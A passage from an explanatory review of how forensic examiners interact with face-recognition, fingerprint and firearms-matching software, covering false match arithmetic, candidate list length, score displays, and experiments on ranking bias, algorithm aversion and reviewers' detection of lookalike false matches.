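10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 strangers.

Suppose also that the culprit is in the gallery in half of all searches, and scores at least 98 in 95% of those. Then 1,000 searches return the culprit 475 times and strangers about 10,000 times. All of these candidates score 98 or more, but only about 4.5% of them are the culprit.

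That percentage is an average over the whole list. The candidate at rank 1 is usually more likely to be the culprit than the one at rank 10, but only 475 of the 1,000 lists contain the culprit, so rank 1 cannot be right more than 47.5% of the time. For candidates to have the 98% chance that the score seems to indicate, the false match rate would have to be about one in a billion, and the program would still have to find 95% of the enrolled culprits.

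Changing only the size of the gallery gives these results:

| People in the gallery | Strangers returned per search | Share of candidates who are the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 1 million | 1 | 32% |
| 10 million | 10 | 4.5% |
| 50 million | 50 | 0.9% |

In reality, a larger gallery would also contain the culprit more often, which is why police want one. If the software instead returns a fixed list of 20, and the list includes the culprit in the same 475 searches, culprits make up 475 of 20,000 candidates, or 2.4%, whatever the size of the gallery.

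NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the related formula for the chance that a search for someone outside the gallery returns at least one stranger:

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

FMR is the false match rate and N is the number of people in the gallery. When N × FMR is far below 1, the formula gives approximately N × FMR. In the example, N × FMR is 10, so the chance that at least one stranger falsely matches is above 99.99%.

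This arithmetic treats a search as N separate comparisons against the same threshold. NIST says that most search programs work this way but a significant minority do not. Some adjust the highest scores so that a larger gallery does not produce more false candidates, and the table above would be wrong for those programs. The arithmetic also assumes one photograph per person and no cap on the length of the list. The formula for the chance of at least one stranger requires the comparisons to be independent, but the average of 10 strangers does not.

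False match rates differ between demographic groups, so the assumption that one rate applies to everyone is the hardest to defend. In Grother's results for one program at a fixed threshold, two different men aged 20 to 35 matched about once in 24,000 comparisons if both were born in Poland, and about once in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana. A gallery with many men of the culprit's age and origin will therefore return more strangers than one would expect from its average rate. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the National Physical Laboratory tested the program behind the British national database at a lower setting and found that searches for people who were not in the gallery returned someone 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects (9.9% for Black women).

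Image quality also affects the false match rate. Grother warns that very small images, such as one of 32 by 24 pixels, can get high similarity scores when compared with images of other people. The false match rate that a maker measured on passport photographs may be far lower than the rate for frames from a shop camera.

### Why larger galleries bring closer lookalikes

A larger gallery also makes the highest-scoring stranger look more like the culprit. The culprit's own score depends only on two photographs, so it stays the same as the gallery grows, but each added person is another chance for a stranger to score higher. If strangers' scores followed a normal curve, the highest would keep rising, but more and more slowly, since about one stranger in 1,000 would score more than 3.1 standard deviations above the average, one in a million more than 4.8, and one in 100 million more than 5.6.

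Measurements show the same effect. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found that the best non-matching scores from a whole gallery were centred higher than the scores of ordinary non-mated pairs. According to Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Pangelinan's group reported in 2024 that strangers' scores rose as the number of people enrolled grew, while those of true matches barely moved. Argueta's group also measured the effect themselves before testing witnesses, by searching for eight men in three galleries. The closest stranger's average cosine similarity was 0.18 in a gallery of 500 images, 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of 24,000. With so few men, only the difference between the smallest and largest galleries was statistically significant.

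The people in a gallery who resemble the culprit in broad ways affect a search the most. Argueta and colleagues note that doubling the number of men in the gallery makes a search for a man less accurate but does not noticeably affect a search for a woman.

Good software can still find people in very large galleries. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and, in 2026, searched for it with ten programs. Searches with photographs from other years, including one in full profile, returned the portrait at rank 1 with a high score. At least one difficult photograph did not return it in the top 50. This demonstration used only one man's face, but it explains why an examiner may come to expect the right person at the top. When the culprit is not in the gallery, a program that usually ranks the culprit first will instead put the closest lookalike among 12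 million people there.

### How long should the list be?

Lists from face searches can be much longer than the 10 to 20 candidates that fingerprint examiners typically compare. The National Physical Laboratory assumed up to 200 candidates for a search after a crime, though it noted that real lists may be somewhat shorter. It assumed up to six for an officer who photographs someone in the street. Argueta and colleagues report that before Robert Williams was wrongfully arrested in Michigan, the examiner picked the ninth image from the state police's list of 243.

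A longer list is more likely to include a culprit whom the software ranks poorly, but it also gives the examiner more innocent people to reject. Suppose an examiner has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each innocent person and judges each one independently. The chance of at least one false identification is then about 10% with 10 innocent people, 39% with 50 and 63% with 100. Lower-ranked candidates look less like the culprit, so the real increase should be smaller.

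In one 2018 experiment, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson had Australian government employees who compared faces for a living work through lists of 10, 50 and 100 images. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer hits. More false alarms are expected, because a longer list gives more chances for one. The loss of hits is more damaging to the case for long lists, because people missed faces they would have found on a shorter one. Faster judgements were also more accurate, which suggests that spending longer on a list did not make up for its length, though easy faces may have been quicker to judge.

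Those results are eight years old, and better ranking has since weakened the reason for long lists, but short lists are still not easy to examine. Clothier and colleagues compared older and newer face-search programs in 2024 and found that the better programs made the task harder for people, because the strangers they returned were easier to confuse with the person in the photograph. An agency that replaces its software may therefore need to test its list length again, even if the old length worked well.

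### What else is on the screen

Agencies choose what to show examiners alongside the score. The Dutch police's fingerprint list shows the print, a file number and the score. According to Gibb and Riemen, examiners cannot open names or other irrelevant details from the list, and the case appears only as a police case number, an identifier for the mark and the unit that entered it. The technology doesn't require these limits. A gallery can attach any information to an image, and one of Grother's examples labels a face with a name, an airport, a date and a flight number.

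The age of a photograph helps the examiner compare faces, because it affects how much change to expect. In the Williams case, the gallery image was an outdated driving-licence photograph. A criminal record does not help with the comparison, so an interface that shows or hides all the biographical details together will either show irrelevant ones or hide useful ones.

Fingerprint programs can also mark the minutiae they have encoded on the image, and a "skeletonise" tool traces the ridges as thin lines, which helps an examiner find places where a ridge breaks off unnaturally. That makes errors like the two scratches in the burglary easier to spot. Some examiners add their own colours to record how confident they are in each feature. An examiner cannot check a face template in a similar way, because its numbers do not correspond to features such as a nose or an eyebrow.

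The monitor affects what the examiner can see, but Gibb and Riemen say that makers and users of these systems often overlook it. If an agency replaces a broken high-quality screen with an ordinary office one, fine ridge detail that the software used may no longer be clear to the examiner.

### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

At the Netherlands Forensic Institute, Ramos and colleagues took scores from the Motorola system, without looking inside its formula, and converted each into a likelihood ratio. Their alternative to a common source was that the mark came from a random finger of some other, unrelated person, so the ratio is

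LR = P(score | same finger) ÷ P(score | another person's finger).

Each probability needs its own set of scores. For the top line, the researchers recorded 26 people moving their fingers on a scanner, cut the recordings into simulated marks with eight minutiae, and compared those with the same people's prints. For the bottom line, they compared the mark in the case with 200,000 prints from the Dutch police database.

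The person at rank 3 in the window-frame burglary had a score of 1,905. If 2% of same-finger comparisons and 0.001% of different-finger comparisons score close to 1,905, the likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.00001, or 2,000. An examiner can judge from this ratio, but not from the score alone, how strongly the score supports a common source.

If the burglar is again one of a million equally likely people, a ratio of 2,000 leaves odds of only about 1 to 500 that this candidate is the source. The person at rank 1, with a score of 2,410, would probably get an even higher ratio, but the examiner ruled that person out by looking at the ridges. A ratio calculated from the score contains only the information in the score. Ramos and colleagues therefore offer it as a complement to the examiner's comparison, especially when the examiner is unsure.

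They tested the conversion with a measure that penalises ratios pointing the wrong way, especially large ones. A perfect method scores 0, and a method that always gives a ratio of 1, which provides no information, scores 1. The standard statistical method scored 0.16 on the simulated marks. It fits one smooth curve to all the scores, which suits the Motorola system badly because so many pairs get exactly −1. A new method that handled the three ranges of scores separately scored 0.14 on the simulated marks and 0.165, slightly worse, on marks from real cases.

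The real marks came from only 58 originals, which the researchers divided into smaller groups of minutiae. Nobody knew for certain who had left the marks, so the researchers relied on examiners' earlier identifications. The test therefore shows that the ratios mostly match examiners' conclusions on marks clear enough to identify. Another fingerprint system would give different scores and need its own conversion.

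### Opening up the score for firearms examiners

A likelihood ratio makes a score easier to interpret but does not show where the score came from. Krishnan and Hofmann (2021), in *Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)*, proposed a display that would show this to firearms examiners. Each land, a raised strip inside a gun barrel, scrapes a band of fine scratches onto a bullet as it passes. The pistols in their example have six lands, so each bullet carries six bands. A machine-learning program compares every band on one bullet with every band on the other bullet and gives each of the 36 pairs a score between 0 and 1.

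The examiner opens the results one layer at a time:

1. A coloured grid of scores for whole bullets.
2. A grid of the 36 scores for pairs of bands. If the bullets came from the same gun, the six pairs on the diagonal should be close to 1.
3. The two "signatures" for a chosen pair, lined up. A signature is a graph of the scratches after the software has removed the curve of the bullet.
4. The places where the software decided that each band ends and the neighbouring groove begins.
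5. The two profiles side by side, which show the surface before the software removed the curve.
6. Scans of the two bands.

In one of their examples, five of the six pairs score close to 1 and the sixth about 0.6. A single score for the bullets would not show the low one. With the layers, the examiner can open that pair and check whether the software put the edge of a groove in the wrong place or the bullet is damaged. A faulty measurement would be a reason to distrust the low score, while real differences in the scratches would be evidence against the bullets having come from the same gun.

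Krishnan and Hofmann put the scores first because, they argue, people interpret uncertain numbers best before other information has tired them, and examiners who saw the scans first would form an opinion and then override the program. Swofford and Champod's level 2 uses the opposite order, so that the examiner's opinion is independent of the software. By the sixth layer of Krishnan and Hofmann's display, the examiner looks at the scratches with the program's answer already in mind. They consider this an advantage because the examiner would then need a good reason to disagree. They support the design with other researchers' experiments on reading graphs, combining clues and trusting automation, but those experiments cannot establish whether firearms examiners would catch more of the program's errors this way or accept more of them.

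## Do rankings and scores sway examiners?

Rankings sway fingerprint examiners. In the main experiment with working examiners, whether they missed a true match depended partly on its position in the candidate list, and false identifications were more likely near the top. Scores seem to matter less, though most of the evidence comes from people who don't compare faces professionally. Experts also make the opposite mistake of disregarding software that would have improved their decisions.

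### Moving the true match up and down the list

*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) describes an experiment in which 23 fingerprint examiners worked through thousands of AFIS candidate lists as part of their normal casework. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) reports a total of 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. That averages 160 lists per examiner and 15 candidates per list.

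Some of the lists included the true match, which the researchers placed at the very top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom. (*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes the whole list as shuffled, but the researchers themselves reported moving the true match.) A print is no harder to compare at rank 15 than at rank 1. So if easy and hard prints were spread evenly across the four positions, any difference in how often examiners missed the match must come from its position.

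The true match's position on the list affected how often examiners excluded it and how often they called it inconclusive, probably because of what they expected to find. Most AFIS hits are at rank 1, so an examiner who nears the bottom of a list without finding one has good reason to think the search has failed, and may look less carefully at the remaining candidates. In the window-frame burglary, an examiner who identified the person at rank 3 might have excluded the same person at rank 15, even though the ridges were the same.

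False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, and examiners made them even when the true match was further down. An innocent person then becomes a lead. If the laboratory lets examiners stop after an identification, as North Carolina's does, nobody may ever look at the matching print.

A print's position in the list affected examiners most when they spent less time on the comparison. The scores of the matching prints had no effect on them.

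The result for missed matches is stronger than the one for false identifications. In an ordinary search, the non-matching print at the top of the list is also the one the software found most similar to the mark, so even an examiner who ignored rank would make more false identifications there. Moving only the true match does not separate the effect of rank from the effect of similarity. Comparing positions also cannot show whether examiners would do better with no ranking at all, since some print always has to come first.

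Dror and Wertheim also found no guidelines on whether examiners should change the amount of evidence they require when a candidate comes from AFIS. The software has improved since 2011, which could make the problem better or worse. Better software puts the true match at the top of the list more often, so fewer matches appear lower down, where examiners tend to miss them, but it also gives examiners more reason to expect nothing useful there.

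Missed matches can be as serious as false identifications. Gibb and Riemen point out that an offender whom an examiner misses may commit more crimes, and someone else may go to prison for the first one. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* looks at cases in which the first and final fingerprint reports disagreed. The most common error, in 23 cases (29%), was a missed identification for lack of a suitable candidate. In one of them, examiners found that a print from the bathroom where a murder took place was not James Blackmon's, but nobody found out whose it was. Blackmon was convicted in 1988 and exonerated in 2019, after examiners reported that the print came from another man, James Leach. The tally does not show how many of the 23 misses were related to how a list was ranked.

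### Random scores beside faces

Stewart and Kukucka tested the effect of scores directly in a 2025 experiment. They recruited 156 American adults online and told them they were helping to compare two face-search programs. The researchers dropped seven who guessed the real purpose, leaving 149. Each participant saw a surveillance image of a real criminal suspect and three candidates that the program had supposedly found. The candidates were actually lookalikes the researchers had collected with a reverse image search, so none was the suspect.

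The three candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, assigned to the faces at random. Participants rated how similar each face was to the suspect's on a 1-to-7 scale, then picked the culprit or chose "none of them".

The scores changed how similar the faces looked. On average, participants rated the face scored 98 at 4.21, the one scored 90 at 3.58, and the one scored 84 at 3.20. But the scores did not change whom participants accused. Of the 110 people who picked somebody, 34.5% chose the candidate with the highest score, 31.8% the middle one and 33.6% the lowest.

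With only 110 choices, this null result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the top candidate's share runs from about 26% to 44%. If a score of 98 raised a candidate's chance of being picked from 33% to 40%, an experiment of this size could easily have missed it. An increase like that would matter in a police force that runs thousands of searches.

The design also limits what we can conclude about scores in general. All three scores were high, and no group saw the faces without scores. Participants may have taken even an 84 as a sign that the program had found a good match. If so, the scores might have encouraged them to accuse someone without affecting whom they accused, and the experiment could not have detected that.

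The result for similarity ratings has a different weakness. The candidate with a score of 98 was always the first of the three, and the one with an 84 was always the last. The order could therefore equally explain the difference in ratings, which Stewart and Kukucka attribute to the scores. This is a serious possibility because Dror and colleagues' examiners responded to position and not to scores. Since score and order always matched, the null result also applies to a high score and first place together.

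A second task replaced the scores with a line of biography. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The biographies were again assigned at random. Of the 84 participants who accused somebody, 51.2% chose the man with the criminal record, 26.2% the man who had been in prison and 22.6% the veteran.

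So more than a quarter of the accusations went to someone who could not have committed the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates. That fits an attention check at the end, on which only 21 participants made fewer than two errors. The researchers had planned to exclude the rest, but kept them after finding that this would remove most of the sample.

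A criminal record may be more persuasive than a score, but the difference between the two tasks could also come partly or entirely from the faces they used. The men were white in the task with scores and Black in the one with biographies. Most participants were white, and people find it harder to compare faces of another race. Harder comparisons are also more open to bias.

Neither task included the true culprit, so every accusation was a mistake. In the task with scores, 74% of participants accused someone. The experiment measures only false identifications, so it cannot show whether a high score beside the right face helps people find it, or whether a low score leads them to reject it. The results also can't be used to calculate d′ (how well people distinguish matches from non-matches) or c (how inclined they are to declare a match), because both require mated pairs, which are images of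 the same person.

Stewart and Kukucka think their experiment probably understates the problem. The candidates in it did not look much like the suspects, whereas a search of millions of photographs would return closer lookalikes, and its lists had three faces instead of dozens. But the participants had no training, little experience and nothing at stake. Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that professional face examiners tend to be more cautious than novices, which would give some protection against accusing the wrong person.

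Cautious examiners may still be swayed, though. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that directly compared how easily forensic experts and novices are biased. In that 2019 study, van den Eeden and colleagues sent experienced crime-scene investigators and undergraduates to a mock crime scene, and misleading information affected both groups about equally. This is indirect evidence, because investigating a scene is a different job from comparing faces. In any case, many people who review face searches are closer to novices than to professional examiners. According to a 2023 US government report that Stewart and Kukucka cite, only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

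### "Same person" and "different people"

Some programs give a verdict instead of a number. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of such verdicts on 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 people who gave wrong answers about photographs of celebrities, which left 343.

Each participant judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit. They answered on a scale from "absolutely certain" that the two were different people to "absolutely certain" that they were the same person, with "not sure" in the middle. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label with each pair, either a green one reading "same person" or an orange one reading "different people". About half of these participants were told that the labels came from a computer, and about half that they came from a human. Every pair appeared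 with the green label for some participants and the orange one for others, so the researchers could compare answers about the same pair under different labels.

Unlike Stewart and Kukucka, Howard and colleagues included mated pairs, so they could calculate both d′ and c. In the table, every answer above "not sure" counts as a judgement that the faces belonged to the same person.

| Label | Mated pairs judged the same | Non-mated pairs judged the same | d′ | c |
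|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels mainly changed the criterion. People who saw "same person" needed less resemblance to agree, so they accepted more pairs, both mated and non-mated. Overall accuracy was similar with the two labels (73% and 75%), so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the change, as with Benk and Miller's two analysts.

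Agreement reached after seeing the label is also weaker evidence. A judgement that two faces were the same had a likelihood ratio of about 3.9 when participants made it despite an orange label, and about 2.9 when they made it with a green one. Someone who later relied on the judgement could not tell which label the participant had seen.

Fysh and Bindemann had found in 2018 that similar labels changed people's answers, and suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces. If so, d′ should fall whenever a label is shown. Howard and colleagues found no significant fall and concluded that the labels affect the decision, not attention. The confidence intervals for the two labels do not overlap, which is good evidence that the criterion shifted. The evidence that ability stayed the same is weaker, because the d′ of 1.24 under the green label is lower than the other two, and a small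 loss could go undetected with intervals this wide.

Howard and colleagues say that the labels moved judgements by a full step on the scale, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person". That is how far the decision threshold moved in the middle of the scale, but the average answer moved by 0.39 of a step. The difference was statistically significant for 6 of the 12 pairs taken individually. Most people who would have rejected a pair showing two different people still rejected it when the label was wrong.

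Participants reacted the same way whether the label came from a computer or a person. Beforehand, 18% of those asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify someone, compared with 8% of those asked about computers, but this stated distrust did not change the label's effect. This is evidence against the idea that the problem is special deference to machines. A colleague's opinion might do just as much harm, which is one reason laboratories use blind verification. The result also suggests that asking examiners whether they trust the software is a poor way to measure its influence on them.

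The figures can also be read as evidence of under-reliance. Suppose the labels came from a program that was right about 95% of pairs, and people responded to them as these participants did. With equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs, people would be right about 77% of the time, compared with 75% on their own and 95% for the program alone. They would occasionally follow the program's mistakes, but would ignore its correct labels far more often.

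These participants had reason to be wary, because nobody had told them how accurate the labels were, and about half the labels in the whole experiment were wrong. Howard and colleagues also doubt that the result transfers directly to forensic work. An examiner may have weeks to study two images, may learn how the software behaves, or may have to decide independently before someone else combines that decision with the software's result. Howard and colleagues expect more trouble at borders and airports, where staff have seconds.

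### When experts disregard the software

People often reject statistical advice even when they know it is better than their own judgement. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and Swofford and Champod use it to explain why fingerprint examiners have been slow to adopt statistical tools.

The argument began in 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules across twenty studies of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The rules consistently did better. Clinical psychologists responded with hostility and did not change how they worked. Thirty years later, when there were nearly 90 studies, Meehl complained that hardly half a dozen showed even a weak tendency in the clinicians' favour, and that practice had still not changed.

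Meehl and William Grove later listed likely reasons for the resistance, including fear of unemployment, professional self-image and a general dislike of computers that compete with human minds. They thought the biggest reason was poor training in scientific habits of thought. Doctors raised many of the same objections in the 1990s against evidence-based medicine, a movement to base treatment on research findings more than on clinical experience. Their resistance faded over two decades, with a new generation of doctors, and medical schools almost everywhere now teach evidence-based medicine.

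In experiments reported in 2014, Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for accurate forecasts and let them choose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a human, either themselves or another participant. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. In one task the humans' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Participants were more likely to give up on a model than on a person after the same mistake.

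Examiners who use AFIS often see it return wrong candidates. On a list of 20, at least 19 are wrong, and in many searches all 20 are. By Dietvorst and colleagues' account, this should make examiners distrust the software. But a wrong candidate is not an error in the same sense as a wrong forecast, since the software only lists the most similar candidates, and examiners may regard wrong ones as a normal part of searching. Dietvorst and colleagues' results also need qualifying, because Logg and colleagues, cited by Swofford and Champod, argue that people are not averse to algorithms in general, particularly before they get feedback on an algorithm's accuracy.

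Swofford and Champod report that fingerprint examiners' reactions to statistical tools have ranged from passive scepticism to outright opposition. They think the stated reasons are often an excuse for rejecting every available method. Some of the reasons are good, however. Refusing to buy or use a tool is also different from overruling its output, and laboratories that never adopt one have no record of what their examiners would have done with its results.

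The same examiner can therefore rely too much on one kind of software output and too little on another. When a statistical program measures the strength of a match, examiners can see that the result competes with their own opinion, and they can decline to use it. They accept the ranking of a candidate list as part of the search rather than as an opinion, so it can influence them without their deciding to trust it.

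Examiners also differ from one another. CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre based at Iowa State University, studied a year of AFIS searches in one crime laboratory. One examiner concluded that 13.3% of AFIS results showed a possible association between the mark and a candidate, and another reached that conclusion for 27.1%. Some of the gap may come from differences in the marks each examiner received and chose to search. If the rest reflects different standards, an average for over-reliance or under-reliance would not describe either examiner.

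Judges are the best-known example of officials who overrule software. In many American courts, they receive a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* and found that judges often override the tools. Introducing the scores has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

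A judge may have good reason to override a score. A risk tool uses recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history, while a judge may also notice remorse or a gang tattoo. Some of what a judge notices, such as a defendant's manner in court, is uninformative, and fatigue can also affect the decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only limited evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse. Judges also aim to punish and to deter others, so they may imprison a defendant even if they accept that the defendant is unlikely to reoffend.

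Only part of this applies to examiners. They too can see things that the software cannot detect, such as a scar. But they have no other goals to weigh, such as punishment or deterrence. They decide only whether two impressions or two faces have the same source, so an examiner who rejects a correct recommendation has made an error.

The tools also differ in quality. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite put the accuracy of six pretrial instruments between 0.64 and 0.73, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Frequent overrides may be sensible with a tool that weak. On clear photographs, a good face-search program almost always ranks the right person first if that person is in the gallery. An examiner who overruled it as often as judges overrule risk scores would lose many true matches.

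Judges also differ from examiners in that software doesn't select the defendants they decide about. An examiner who ignores every score on the screen still chooses among the 20 people the software selected. A high rate of overrides in court is therefore no evidence that a ranking has little influence in a laboratory.

### Is it reasonable to favour the top candidate?

The experiments treat any effect of position as a bias, but a real ranking contains information about who left the mark. *Next Generation Identification system* describes the FBI's tests of its own software for searching crime-scene marks. For fingerprints, the difference between the first and second scores was the best sign that the top candidate was the true source. As the software has become more accurate, FBI examiners have come to compare fewer candidates per search.

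A ranking could justify treating candidates differently. Suppose a laboratory's records of 1,000 searches put the true source at rank 1 in 400 cases, somewhere between ranks 2 and 20 in 60, and nowhere on the list in 540. Before an examiner compares the prints, the odds that the person at rank 1 is the source are 2 to 3. For an average candidate lower down, they are about 1 to 316. If the laboratory requires odds of 1,000 to 1 before it names anybody, the comparison must yield a likelihood ratio of 1,500 for the top candidate and about 316,000 for one of the others. On these assumptions, examiners *should* accept a likelihood ratio about 200 times lower at rank 1.

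On this view, part of what Dror and colleagues observed might be sensible behaviour. An examiner with limited time who wants to find as many true sources as possible will spend most of that time near the top of the list, where they usually appear. This would mean missing some matches at the bottom but finding more at the top.

Information from outside the comparison can also improve accuracy. In *A Biased Opinion*, participants compared fingerprints after learning the result of a DNA test in the same fictitious case. The DNA result influenced them more when the prints were harder to compare. It raised accuracy when it was correct and participants were otherwise doing poorly, and lowered accuracy when it was misleading and they were otherwise doing well.

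However, the calculation for rank 1 wrongly treats the ranking and the examiner's comparison as separate evidence. The software also ranked the candidates by comparing their ridges with the mark, so an examiner who sees that 12 minutiae agree and is then reassured by the high rank has counted the same 12 minutiae twice. In the 540 searches where the source is missing, the person at rank 1 is the closest lookalike in the gallery, so the likelihood ratio for the comparison should be lower. A high rank therefore raises the starting odds but reduces how much the resemblance can add to them.

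The right adjustment also depends on the software and the gallery, and examiners rarely know the figures. In tests reported by CSAFE (2025), examiners searched AFIS for prints whose true source the researchers knew. The correct source was among the top ten results only 41.7% of the time, compared with the 53.4% expected from the quality of the prints. In CSAFE's other study, a search of the county or federal database was nearly five times as likely to lead to a possible association as a search of the state database. An examiner who learned to trust rank 1 on the county system would trust it too much on the state system.

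Kukucka made a more basic objection in 2014, about case information such as a suspect's record. Some practitioners had argued that this information can make examiners more accurate. Kukucka replied that bias can lead them to "the right decision, but for the wrong reasons". A court hears from a fingerprint examiner to learn what the ridges show. If the examiner relied partly on the suspect's record, testimony presented as expertise rests partly on information the court could have weighed for itself.

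The court may then weigh the same information again. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that a suspect left the mark at 1 to 100, the ridge evidence has a likelihood ratio of 50, and the suspect's record for similar burglaries has a likelihood ratio of 4. Combined, these give odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the examiner's opinion already includes the record and the court adds it again, the odds become 8 to 1 and the probability 89%. The case then looks much stronger than it is, even if the examiner compared the prints correctly and the suspect is guilty.

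This reply works less well against rankings. A rank is a measurement, however crude, of whether ridges agree, whereas a criminal record has no bearing on that. Courts are also less likely to hear a rank as separate evidence and count it twice. The stronger objection to letting examiners accept less agreement at rank 1 is that they would be applying a different standard while still reporting an "identification". The American standard bases an identification on the arrangement of features, which a candidate's place on a list does not alter.

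A detective can reasonably use the ranking to decide whom to investigate first, since it is relevant to who is most likely to have left the mark. An examiner can just as reasonably start with the top candidate. The difficulty for the examiner is to follow the ranking when choosing where to look without letting it affect how much agreement they require.

Good intentions are unlikely to be enough to correct for the influence of a ranking. The review of fingerprint examination for the AAAS (2017) draws on the work of the psychologists Wilson and Brekke, who argued that people can correct for an unwanted influence only if they are aware of it, want to correct for it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their own judgement to do so. An examiner may know that the top-ranked candidate is tempting and sincerely want to resist, but cannot tell by introspection whether the ranking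 changed a particular decision, or by how much.

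## Can examiners catch the software's mistakes?

Examiners can catch many of the software's mistakes, but fewer than their general skill would suggest. Even an examiner who never sees a rank or score can accept the wrong candidate, because the software's false matches are the pairs of faces or fingerprints that look most alike. This problem is separate from automation bias, so hiding the score may reduce the bias without making lookalikes easier to tell apart.

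### The lookalikes that fool face programs

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how well people spot the false matches of four commercial face recognition programs. The programs compared 2,290 photographs of 2,087 people, and the researchers picked out pairs of different people that a program would have declared a match.

They did this at three levels of strictness. Pairs at the lower level scored between the thresholds that admit 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 non-mated pairs. Pairs at the medium level scored between the 1-in-10,000 and 1-in-100,000 thresholds, and pairs at the higher level scored between the 1-in-100,000 and 1-in-1,000,000 thresholds.

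The 801 reviewers were volunteers who received no training. Each judged 12 pairs from a single program: three non-mated pairs from each level and three mated pairs. They had no time limit, though most finished within ten minutes. They saw only the faces, without scores or verdicts, so the software's output could not sway them.

The table shows the share of false matches that reviewers caught, with d′ (how well they told mated from non-mated pairs) in brackets. The shares for individual programs are calculated from the paper's d′ and c values. An answer of "not sure" counts as catching the mistake.

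| Strictness | All programs | Program A | Program B | Program C | Program D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 91% (1.81) | 94% (1.92) | 93% (1.94) | 89% (1.73) | 90% (1.73) |
| Medium | 90% (1.70) | 90% (1.62) | 89% (1.72) | 89% (1.71) | 90% (1.77) |
| Higher | 79% (1.24) | 84% (1.31) | 76% (1.19) | 71% (1.06) | 83% (1.44) |

Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the non-mated pairs at the lower level and 21% at the higher one. Wrong acceptances therefore more than doubled, which the paper's discussion incorrectly describes as detection falling by more than half.

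The four programs were about equally accurate, and each missed no more than 1% of true matches at any threshold. Yet at the higher level, reviewers wrongly accepted about 29% of program C's false matches and less than 17% of A's and D's. An agency that compared only the programs' own error rates would miss this difference. But each program contributed only three non-mated pairs per level, so one pair of unusually close lookalikes could explain much of the gap, even if many reviewers judged it.

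The criterion, c, also fell, from 0.46 at the lower level to 0.18 at the higher one. Edakoth and colleagues take this to mean that reviewers became less conservative, but reviewers may well have applied the same standard throughout, with more of the closer lookalikes meeting it. Reviewers saw the levels mixed in random order, and the researchers used the same hit rate, 67%, in the calculation for every level. With a fixed hit rate, any rise in false alarms lowers both d′ and c.

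At that hit rate, reviewers also failed to recognise a third of the mated pairs. Suppose a program at the higher level declares 1,000 matches, of which 990 are right and 10 are wrong. Reviewers like these would reject 8 of the wrong matches and about 327 of the right ones. They would probably reject fewer right matches in practice, because the researchers chose the mated pairs with the lowest scores that the program would still accept. Reviewers may also have been encouraged to answer "different people" because three-quarters of the pairs were non-mated.

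False matches could be harder or easier to catch in police work than in the test. Every photograph in the test was a sharp, evenly lit frontal portrait, while an investigator may have only a frame from a shop camera. A police gallery is also far larger than the test's 2,087 people and will contain closer lookalikes. But Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to catch more false matches than their volunteers did.

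### Why a stricter threshold leaves harder mistakes

Raising the threshold first removes the lowest-scoring false matches, which tend to be the pairs a person would also have rejected. The false matches that remain are therefore harder to spot. Edakoth and colleagues compare their results with those from a standard test, the Glasgow Face Matching Test, whose makers used people's judgements to help select the pairs. People score a d′ of 1.64 to 1.75 on short versions of that test, compared with 1.24 on the programs' false matches at the higher threshold.

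A reviewer's error rate on ordinary pairs can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose a program wrongly matches 100 out of a million non-mated pairs, and a reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of non-mated pairs picked at random. It may seem that the reviewer will cut the 100 false matches to 10. But the reviewer sees only the 100 pairs that fooled the program. If 50% of those also fool the reviewer, 50 false matches remain, and the review has only halved them. In general,

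false matches after review = non-mated pairs × false match rate × P(reviewer accepts | program accepts).

The last term has to be estimated by testing examiners on the program's own mistakes, rather than on random pairs or pairs from another program.

A stricter threshold lets fewer mistakes past reviewers, even though the false matches it produces are harder to spot and reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In 10 million non-mated comparisons, a threshold that admits 1 in 1,000 produces 10,000 false matches, and reviewers with the error rates in Edakoth's test would accept about 880 of them. A threshold that admits 1 in 100,000 produces 100 false matches, and the same reviewers would accept a little over 20, about 40 times fewer. This assumes that the few pairs above the highest level tested are no harder than those just below it.

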